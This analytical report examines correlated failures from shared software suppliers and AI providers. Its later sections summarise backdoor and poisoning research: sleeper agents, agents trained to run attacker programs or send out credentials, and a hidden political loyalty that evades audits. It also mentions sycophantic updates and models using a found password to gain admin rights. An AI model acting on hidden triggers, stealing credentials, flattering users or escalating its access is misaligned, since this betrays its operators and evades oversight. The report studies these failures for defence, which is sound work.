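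SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results. An intruder would have to tamper with all three to avoid detection. This is the kind of diversification that Geer and colleagues recommended, applied inside one supplier.

### Kaseya, 2021

Many small businesses pay a managed service provider, a company that runs their computers. Some providers used Kaseya's VSA, software that remotely maintains customers' networks and installs updates automatically. A dentist's office could therefore depend on VSA without having dealt with Kaseya.

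On July 2, 2021, a criminal group called REvil used previously unknown flaws to get past the login on VSA servers that Kaseya's customers ran themselves. The group then sent out ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. TechTarget quotes Kaseya's finding that the attackers used VSA's standard functions to send the ransomware and that nobody had altered VSA's code.

Kaseya (2021) reported that the attackers had breached about 50 of its more than 35,000 customers. Its customers managed 800,000 to 1 million smaller businesses, and the attack compromised 800 to 1,500 of them. Kaseya later put the totals at fewer than 60 customers and fewer than 1,500 businesses (quoted in Rapid7, 2021). If both totals were close to those limits, each breach spread to an average of about 25 businesses.

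Both sets of figures suggest that the attack reached about 0.15 percent of those exposed, but the true share is probably higher. The number of vulnerable organizations must have been smaller than the totals Kaseya gave, because VSA was one of 27 Kaseya products and there was no evidence that the attack affected customers whose VSA ran on Kaseya's own servers. Security experts also told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that it was too early to know the full impact, because the attack came just before a holiday weekend.

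Counting businesses can also hide how much harm each one suffered. Most of the 800 supermarkets in Sweden's Coop chain closed because the attack disabled their cash registers.

Kaseya learned of a possible attack at about 2 p.m. and shut down access to VSA within an hour. It also advised customers to turn off their own servers. According to CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, Kaseya began restoring the service on July 11. The shutdown probably protected many businesses from the attack, but it left customers who had not been attacked without their usual management tool for at least nine days.

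### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon is security software that watches for signs of an attack. On Windows it ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. Customers accepted this risk because software with such deep access is harder for attackers to evade.

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a small file meant to help Falcon detect new attack techniques. The file made Falcon read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a bug in an automatic checker had let the file through, and that the company trusted the checker partly because four earlier files of the same kind had worked.

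CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). It did not affect Macs, Linux machines, or Windows machines that were offline during those 78 minutes.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and some customers had chosen to stay one or two versions behind as a precaution against a bad update. But files like this one went through a faster update channel without these protections, so those customers could still receive the file.

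The CrowdStrike outage grounded flights, cancelled surgeries and disrupted emergency calls. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), Representative Eric Swalwell cited an estimate by the insurance company Parametrix that the outage affected a quarter of the Fortune 500 and caused $5.4 billion in losses. Yet it affected less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, and CrowdStrike had 17.7 percent of the market for this kind of security software. The damage was so large because many of CrowdStrike's customers ran critical services. An AI provider with a modest market share could likewise be involved in a very large failure if its customers included critical hospitals and banks.

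Withdrawing the file prevented more crashes but did not repair the machines that had already crashed, because many could no longer start properly. Technicians had to follow manual instructions to repair them, although Microsoft and CrowdStrike also developed a faster fix for machines in Microsoft's cloud. By July 29, about 99 percent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

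Swalwell also recalled that the security company Symantec had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates gradually, adding a way to undo them automatically and moving code out of the kernel. CrowdStrike promised gradual release for this kind of file only after its own outage in 2024.

### Salesloft Drift, 2025

Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. The connections used OAuth tokens, credentials that let one program use another without the user's password. Salesloft, which owns Drift, held these tokens for many organizations in one place.

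According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and stole the tokens. From August 8 to 18 the intruder used them to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder was mainly looking for more credentials in this data, such as passwords and keys to cloud services.

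The intruder took the tokens and used them directly, and the published accounts don't suggest that Drift's AI did anything wrong. This case is therefore evidence about the danger of storing many organizations' credentials together, not about how models behave.

The often repeated figure of 700 organizations includes potential victims. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Larsen, an analyst at Google, referred to "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Salesforce said that a small number of customers were affected, and The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. Some victims probably never announced it, so 22 is best treated as a minimum.

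Salesloft issued an alert on August 19 and cancelled the tokens with Salesforce's help the next day, which stopped the thefts. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own keys had to cancel those keys themselves. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16, with some connections to other products still missing.

### Comparing the four cases

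| | SolarWinds | Kaseya | CrowdStrike | Salesloft Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or accidental | Malicious | Malicious | Accidental | Malicious |
| Organizations exposed | Up to 18,000 | At most about 1 million | Not known | Over 700 |
| Organizations harmed | About 100 | 800 to 1,500 | Not known; 8.5 million machines | At least 22 |
| Time to detection | About 9 months | Same day | At most 78 minutes | 11 days after the thefts began |
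| Time to repair | Days for a first fix | 9 days until restoration began | 10 days for about 99% of installations | 1 day to cancel tokens; 4 weeks to restore the product |

Privileged access and automatic delivery let these failures spread quickly. CrowdStrike's faulty file installed automatically, and REvil could reach dentists' offices without breaking into each one. People also noticed the fastest failures soonest, because crashed or locked computers are obvious. The SolarWinds and Drift intruders only copied information, so their victims' systems kept working.

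A shared supplier could also stop the harm from spreading. Kaseya closed access within an hour, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the stolen tokens at once. But customers still had to restart crashed machines, recover locked files or replace stolen passwords themselves.

The gap between exposure and harm had different causes in the three incidents. At SolarWinds, it is well explained by the attackers' need to work through their victims by hand, since each victim's network was different. At Kaseya, the ransomware spread automatically, and the gap came at least partly from which servers were vulnerable and how quickly the company reacted. The CrowdStrike incident involved no attacker, and machines were unaffected if they ran another operating system, used an older version of Falcon or were offline.

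### Would automated agents remove the human bottleneck?

Suppose a skilled intruder takes two weeks to explore one organization's network and steal what matters. In the nine months before FireEye's discovery, 20 intruders could have worked through about 390 organizations. Working through all 18,000 would have taken more than 900 intruders. An attacker who could use AI agents instead would need enough computing power to run 900 copies, which is much easier to get than 900 skilled and trustworthy people.

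The Drift case shows that automation can already remove part of this bottleneck without AI. According to Larsen, the intruder used a Python program to automate the theft at each targeted organization. Such a simple program could work because every customer's data was in Salesforce, which organizes records in much the same way for everyone. If the intruder reached all 700 organizations during the 11 days, the average was more than 60 a day.

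The intruder also wanted to use the stolen credentials to enter other systems, but when CyberScoop published its article, Google's investigators had not seen this happen in any current investigation. This step is harder to automate with a fixed program than stealing data, because a password might open a cloud database at one company and a private network at another. An AI agent could try each credential, see what it opened and decide what to do next. Anthropic's models did something similar during a test, when they used a password they had found to gain administrator rights. But in the Nx attack, AI tools on victims' own machines often refused or searched the wrong folder, so attackers can't yet rely on every agent to do this.

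Attackers who automated their work would still need to stay hidden. Suppose each organization under active attack has a 0.5 percent chance of noticing in any month. With 100 victims, the intruders have about a 61 percent chance of getting through a month undetected. With 18,000 victims, they have almost no chance, and one alarm can expose the whole operation, as FireEye's did. Spies therefore have a reason to choose few victims even if agents could handle them all. Ransomware gangs and saboteurs have much less reason to limit their attacks, because they expect their victims to notice.

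The bottleneck might matter least if the harmful agents were ones that organizations had deployed themselves, because nobody would have to guide an intruder through each network. Something would still have to make the agents misbehave.

### The outages of November 2026

Failures that happen close together can seem to have a common cause when they don't. Over about a week in mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA). Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

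The published explanations differ a lot. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a defect in a July fix, which caused trouble when traffic surged while nearly 14 percent of capacity was already offline. Microsoft also said that neither a cyberattack nor AI tools caused the problem. The FAA halted flights across the country after two sites flooded its network with data, including one in Arkansas where a contractor had been installing a router. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

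Independent failures sometimes cluster. If, for illustration, 40 outages of this size occurred at random over a year, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one calendar week had four or more. Seven in a week would be much less likely. But people also report and connect smaller problems once a large outage has made them nervous, so a simple count can exaggerate the coincidence.

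Pressure to change systems quickly may still have linked the outages, even though a fault in a shared model did not. National intelligence director Jay Clayton said the NSA's network had gone down because of security patches, which organizations were rushing to install after AI helped find flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. That pressure explains the Microsoft and FAA outages less well, because Microsoft's defect dated from July and the FAA was replacing old equipment.

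The lack of evidence for a common cause is only partly reassuring. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science, complained in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that nobody had fully explained what happened. Each organization described its own failure, and Hanson found that no federal agency had published a combined account. The federal board that used to review major cyber incidents had been without members since January 2025. If a shared AI model did cause failures at several organizations, separate explanations like these could easily fail to reveal it.

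The rush to install patches could make future failures more correlated. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, recalled waiting to install patches while serving as Chicago's chief information officer, so that others would find any problems first. Goldstein argued that organizations can no longer wait, because attackers began exploiting the PHP flaws within days. If all organizations install a patch on the first day, they fix the flaw sooner, but a faulty patch can break all their systems before anyone can warn the others.

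## Could a model update carry a fault or a compromise to every customer?

AI providers have several times released changes that made their models behave worse for many users, and their own tests usually missed the problem. The published accounts describe flattery, broken code and odd choices of tools, but not misused credentials, and none of the faults seems to have reached every customer of a provider. Deliberately planted behaviour is a separate danger. Researchers have produced it in experiments on small models and found it hard to detect, but this evidence does not come from a leading provider's model.

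### From training data to the customer's agent

Suppose the bank's agent starts restarting the wrong servers, although nobody at the bank has changed anything. The cause could lie at several points between the model's training and its deployment at the bank.

A developer first pretrains a model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web. Post-training on smaller, selected data then turns the model into an assistant or an agent. The finished parameters, also called weights, are stored until serving software loads them onto chips and uses them to choose each token. Routing sends each customer's request to one of many servers. The model also receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions and comes before the user's request. The scaffold connects the model to tools.

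| Point on the route | Who can change it | Who receives the change | What a customer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose text the developer collects, as well as contractors and staff | Users of every model trained on it | Almost nothing |
| Training run | The developer's staff | Users of the new version | A new version, if the provider announces it |
| Stored weights | Staff or intruders who can write to the storage | Everyone whose requests use that copy | Nothing, if the model is API-served |
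| Serving software | Engineers at the provider or a cloud partner | Users of the affected hardware | Only symptoms |
| Routing | The same engineers | Users whose requests go to the wrong servers | Only symptoms |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the product | Users of that product | The text, if the company publishes it |
| Scaffold | The maker of the agent product | Users who install or receive the new version | A version number and release notes |

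Changes near the start of this route spread more widely but more slowly. Someone who posts a malicious document on the web must wait for a developer to collect it, train on it and release the new model, but every customer of that model then receives whatever it learned. An edit to a system prompt can take effect within minutes, but only in the product that uses it. The bank wrote the system prompt if it built its agent on the provider's API, but if it bought a finished agent, the seller can change the prompt overnight.

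### What a fixed snapshot protects against

Providers often offer a model under two kinds of name. A dated name always refers to the same snapshot. An alias, such as the model's name without a date, points to whichever snapshot the provider currently prefers. Customers who use an alias can therefore receive new weights without doing anything. Consumer products tend to work like aliases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch there, all under the same name.

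If 1,000 organizations use dated model names and upgrade when they like, the first to upgrade can discover a problem before it reaches the rest. But a provider can't keep every old snapshot running indefinitely, and when it retires one, every organization still using it must switch by the same date.

Customers can test the replacement first, but they would probably miss a rare fault. An organization that tries 500 typical tasks has about a 5 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. If 1,000 organizations each ran such a test, they would see the fault about 50 times in total, but hardly any would see it twice, and most of those that saw it would probably dismiss it as a one-off.

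A dated model name also fixes only the weights. The provider can still change the serving software and the routing, and faults in both reached Claude's users in 2025.

### Faulty changes in 2025 and 2026

| Episode | What changed | How long it lasted | Who received it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | About 5 days | ChatGPT users of GPT-4o | OpenAI's monitoring and user feedback |
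| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Hours | Users of Grok on X, share unknown | Users noticed |
| Claude, August and September 2025 | Routing and serving software | Up to 6 weeks, including the last repairs | 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour | User complaints |
| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Scaffold and system prompt | 4, 15 and 34 days | Users of three Anthropic products, share unknown | User complaints |

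The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update over a Thursday and Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, which is best read as an upper limit on the number affected. The update was to ChatGPT, so an agent that called a dated snapshot over the API would presumably not have received it.

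OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Results looked good in its standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It expected the effect to be subtle, so it did not announce the update.

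At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, a single xAI employee changed the system prompt of the Grok chatbot's reply feature on X without authorization. Grok then brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or video games. Newsday (2025) reported that xAI admitted the change had circumvented its review process. An employee had also made an unapproved change in February. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the behaviour stopped within a few hours, but xAI took nearly two days to explain it.

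The computer scientist Jen Golbeck told Newsday that Grok's answers made nearly identical points, although chatbots' answers usually vary. An instruction in the prompt can therefore make copies act more alike than their shared weights alone would. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI had to remove another directive in July after Grok began using that name.

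Anthropic's 2025 faults came from three bugs. One sent some requests to servers meant for a different purpose, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third could make the software drop the most probable next token. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the routing fault peaked at 16 percent on August 31. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the API among the affected services, so even a customer on a dated snapshot could receive bad output.

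How much the bugs affected customers depended heavily on where they bought access. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (learn-anthropic.pages.dev, 2025), a condensed copy of Anthropic's account, reports that the routing fault at its peak affected 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's. The other two bugs did not affect either platform. An organization that buys Claude through a cloud partner therefore has some protection against faults in Anthropic's own servers, but a fault in the weights would still reach it.

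The share of requests also understates how many users a fault reaches. The routing fault initially affected 0.8 percent of requests, but about 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Someone who starts 100 unrelated sessions, each with a 0.8 percent chance of a fault, has a 55 percent chance of encountering it at least once. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so affected users could get several bad answers in a row.

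Anthropic identified the problems only after numerous complaints, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes two of the company's explanations. Its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limit when engineers can look at users' conversations. The privacy rules matter for privileged access because only the provider is in a position to notice the same odd behaviour at a hospital and a bank, but both have good reasons not to want it looking at their conversations.

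The 2026 episode involved the scaffold. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code that also affected Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. On March 26 it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and on April 16 it added an instruction to write less. The changes did not affect organizations that called the API directly. Customers had complained for weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it had not been open with them.

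The March 26 bug is the most relevant to agents with credentials. Claude kept working in affected sessions but gradually lost the record of why it had chosen its actions. Users reported that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. An agent that behaves this way while managing a bank's servers could do real damage, although Anthropic did not report any such case. Human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when Anthropic later gave it the faulty code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

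These episodes are good evidence that one change can alter a model's behaviour for many users before the provider notices. They are much weaker evidence about harmful actions, because most of the people affected were chatting or writing code. The symptoms were also easy for users to spot. Users complain when a chatbot flatters them or changes the subject to South Africa, but an agent that created one unnecessary account in every 10,000 sessions might attract no complaints.

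### Planting a backdoor through training data

A backdoor's trigger need not be a strange phrase, as Matsuoka pointed out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It could be a date, a combination of topics or the presence of a particular tool. A tester who doesn't know the trigger may never produce it.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways to tamper with a model. An attacker can hide malicious code in the software or files that load the model, which ordinary malware scanners can look for. An attacker can also poison the training data so that the model learns the behaviour the attacker wants. The weights then contain no malicious code for scanners to find.

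In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models they called sleeper agents. One kind behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, with full control of the training, so the result showed that a backdoor could persist but not that an outsider could insert one.

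An outsider may be able to compromise a model by adding very few documents to its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Adding 250 poisoned documents made models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 percent. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

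This experiment falls far short of demonstrating a compromised agent. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is useless for stealing credentials, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's language.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both missing steps. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent could download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

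With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that would appear naturally on one company's machines. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to put where the agent would read it, the figure was 10.5 percent. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never ran the command, and they scored about as well as clean models on ability tests.

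A customer's agent may meet the trigger only once, so the chance of success in a single try matters more for how many customers an attack affects. The 92.7 percent figure implies that this chance averages at least about 8 percent. If 1,000 organizations' agents each met the trigger once, between about 80 and 927 would run the attacker's program. The single-try chance matters less if the attacker can wait and the trigger is ordinary text, because a busy agent may meet it many times a day.

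It's unclear whether this would work on a leading provider's model. If an attacker needs to control 0.1 percent of the training data, poisoning a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to publish unnoticed. If the number of poisoned documents matters instead, as Souly and colleagues found, training on more data offers little protection. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models were more vulnerable, and the largest still sometimes obeyed when only one token in 200,000 came from the attacker. But they tested only three sizes, all tiny by current standards.

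### Searching for hidden behaviour

Testing is easier when testers know what they are looking for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to have a hidden loyalty to a particular politician. They taught the models to encourage users who already held extreme views to take harmful actions that would benefit the politician. The models did so in about 70 percent of suitable conversations and otherwise behaved normally.

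The researchers then tried to uncover the loyalty through conversation alone, as a customer using a model through an API would have to. They used five standard techniques and found nothing unless the tester knew the politician's name. When the tester knew the name, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 percent of attempts on the three main models. They tried each technique only 30 times per model and level of knowledge, so they could have missed a low success rate. The models only gave advice, and their loyalty appeared less reliably in conversations unlike those in their training.

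Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate 100 random conversations from each dataset. Even when only about 3 percent of the data was poisoned, one of the three conversations rated most alarming came from the poisoned data, which would be enough to start an investigation. They warned that an attacker might write data that looks harmless, and only the developer can run this check.

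Other methods examine a model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes simple detectors, trained on a model's internal activity, that recognized when the 2024 sleeper agents were about to misbehave. The detectors' training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the data that poisoned them and often respond to an incomplete version of the trigger. Its scanner uses both facts to suggest likely triggers and worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, but an agent misusing a credential might act differently at each organization.

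*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases close to the trigger in a reconstruction of a sleeper agent, though none of them set off the behaviour. Such phrases would give an investigator a useful clue but no proof. All of these methods need access to the model's internals, so the hospital and the bank can't use them on an API-served model and have to rely on the provider.

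Customers can inspect their own agent's actions. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight agents to send out the user's credentials once the date reached a chosen year. The agents did this in at least 99.6 percent of requests after that date and never mentioned it in their replies to the user. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the problem, but a monitor that checked each action before it ran caught every theft and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of legitimate actions. All the thefts used the same command, so the monitor might do worse against a more varied attack. The experiment comes closer than the others to an agent misusing real access, but the attacker was the model's publisher, who has far more control than someone posting documents on the web.

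### Signatures and lists of changes

Software companies digitally sign their releases so that anyone can check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since signing. Signing a model's weights would make it harder for an intruder to swap them for another set in storage, but a signature does not show how the model will behave. If a developer trains a model on poisoned data and signs the result, the signature is still valid. SolarWinds' signature on its software was likewise valid, and could not reveal the malware that intruders had added while the company was building it. Customers of a model served through an API never receive the weights, so they cannot check a signature on them.

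A list of changes is also less informative for a model than for ordinary software. A programmer can read the lines of code that differ between two versions, but two snapshots of a model differ in billions of numbers. Even a change in plain English can surprise the people who wrote it. The instruction that Anthropic added in April 2026 only limited the length of Claude Code's messages. Weeks of testing had shown no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation.

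Attackers face the same uncertainty. A person who poisons web pages can't test the finished model before its release, and the planted behaviour must survive everything the developer does in between. The backdoor survived post-training in experiments by Hu and colleagues, where the success rate for the ordinary trigger was 92.0 percent after the first stage and 92.7 percent after the last. A leading developer's post-training is much more extensive and might weaken a backdoor more. An insider could avoid most of this difficulty by adding the behaviour late in training.

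Someone who can edit a system prompt or the serving software doesn't need a backdoor in the weights. The xAI employee changed Grok's behaviour across X with one edit, and the intruder who added a prompt to Amazon's coding assistant got it into an official release. Such changes reach fewer customers than poisoned weights would, and a company that keeps good records can find and reverse them quickly. By August 5, 2026, Matsuoka's search had found no public case of someone planting a dormant instruction, triggering it later and causing destruction through many agents at once, although researchers had demonstrated the separate steps.

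## Are open-weight models correlated differently from models served over an API?

Yes. Organizations that use the same model over an API are more likely to suffer a fault on the same day, because the provider can change or withdraw the model for all of them at once. Organizations that run their own copies of an open-weight model don't share this point of failure. But their copies can all keep the same flaw indefinitely, and nobody can correct it for all of them.

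Open-weight models can also be served over an API. Some companies rent one from a hosting firm, which can change or withdraw it for its customers much as Anthropic can with Claude. Correlation depends more on who controls the running copies than on whether the weights are public. The comparison below assumes that each organization runs its own copy of the open-weight model.

| | API-served model | Open-weight model |
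|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The provider, for everyone | Each organization, for its own copy |
| How fast a fault spreads | Minutes to days | As fast as people download the faulty version |
| How fast a fix spreads | Hours to days once the provider has one | Months or longer, and some copies never get it |
| Who can see misuse across customers | The provider, in part | Nobody |
| Who can switch it off | The provider, or a government that orders it to | Each organization separately |

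*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could publish a better version, but the old copies would keep running until their owners replaced them.

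More people also tend to handle an open-weight model before it reaches its users. One person may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, and another may compress the result and share it again. Casper and colleagues warn that any of these people could introduce harmful behaviour, including a backdoor. That would affect only the people who downloaded that version or one derived from it, whereas an intruder at a provider could affect every customer.

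### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On June 12, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

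The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed no special danger, since several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and the government lifted its controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products the next day and was due to return to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms later.

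The controls lasted 18 days. News reports agree on the main events, but Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounded the length of the shutdown down to two weeks, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, rounded it up to about three.

Customers probably lost less than this suggests. Fable 5 was three days old, so few could have built much on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. An agent set up to use only Fable 5 would have stopped until someone switched it to another model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might also have to control automated requests from internal tools and agents. Another law firm, Steptoe, advised companies not to rely on a single model for anything critical.

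The episode is good evidence that a provider can stop a model everywhere on the same day. If Fable 5 agents had been misusing their credentials, the suspension would have halted all of them, but it would not have deleted accounts they had created or cancelled keys they had copied. The suspension would also have stopped agents doing necessary work. If the bank in the earlier example had relied on Fable 5 to restart its payment servers at night, nothing would have restarted them that weekend unless the bank had a backup.

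A second provider might not have been a complete backup. Sobhan reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. An organization that uses models from two American companies can still lose access to both for the same reason.

The repair also changed the service for everyone, because the new filter blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic sends blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, but an unattended agent could switch models mid-task without anyone noticing.

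Four days after the shutdown began, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. A government could have ordered websites to stop offering it, but could not have withdrawn copies people had already downloaded.

### What a provider can see

A provider's contracts with its customers partly determine how much odd behaviour it can notice across them. Anthropic's defences for Fable 5 include reviewing past use for patterns of misuse, which requires records. Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their requests or the model's answers. Filters that check requests as the model handles them can still work for these customers, but an investigator could not go back a month later to see what their agents had done.

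Cloud resale can further reduce what the provider sees. When a hospital buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company may hold the account details and logs, depending on the contract, so Anthropic might not know where a suspicious request came from. Still, a partial view across thousands of customers is much better than having each organization see only its own copy, as happens with open-weight models.

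### The survey of 175,000 Ollama hosts

Ollama is a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. By default it accepts requests only from the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys searched for computers opened in this way, and SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026) reports that they found 175,108 in 130 countries over 293 days. China had a little over 30 percent of them, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the United States, Germany and France were among the other countries with the most.

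The owners seem to have acted separately, but they made similar choices. Meta's Llama was the most common model family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, whether the researchers counted computers, observations or days. Most models were compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, and one such format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48 percent of the computers. Slightly over 48 percent offered tool calling, which lets a model send requests to other software.

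Roughly 84,000 computers in the survey offered tool calling, but that does not show that anyone had connected a tool or given the model a credential. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of the number of agents, and the number with privileged access is probably far smaller. Many of the computers were on home internet connections, and 36 percent appeared only once. The survey also misses companies that keep their models behind a firewall, because it covers only computers left open to the internet.

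SentinelLABS describes the result as a monoculture, in which one flaw in how compressed models handle certain text could expose a large share of the computers at once. This description partly confuses a format with a model. Llama and Qwen2 have different parameters even when both are compressed in the Q4_K_M format, so a disposition that one acquired in training need not exist in the other. A bug in the code that reads the format could affect both, but an owner can update that code without changing the model.

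The survey is better evidence that fixes would spread slowly. SentinelLABS could not identify the type of network for nearly a fifth of the computers, and found that security teams often can't tell who is responsible for a given computer. If someone discovered a dangerous flaw in Llama, Meta could announce it but could not contact most of the people running the model.

### Political trigger words in DeepSeek-R1

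CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote worse code when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. The researchers ran the weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's service could not have affected the results. They combined 50 coding tasks with 121 prompt versions, most of which specified who the code was for, and ran each combination five times.

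Vulnerable code appeared in 19 percent of answers when the prompt did not say who the code was for, and in 27.2 percent when it was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so the difference is about 20 answers. With 120 versions compared against the plain one, a few would stand out by chance. But mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement all led to significantly less secure code, which makes chance a less likely explanation. An AI model graded the answers, with 91 percent accuracy on a sample of 85 that a person also graded.

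CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Training it to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected unrelated work.

Every copy of R1 presumably has this disposition, but it would not make every organization fail together. A Tibetan clinic and a Uyghur charity that both used R1 would keep getting less secure code, while a bank in Ohio would see little difference. An attacker who knew this could look for flaws in the clinic's and the charity's software first. The bank would be unlikely to find the problem in its own tests and warn anyone.

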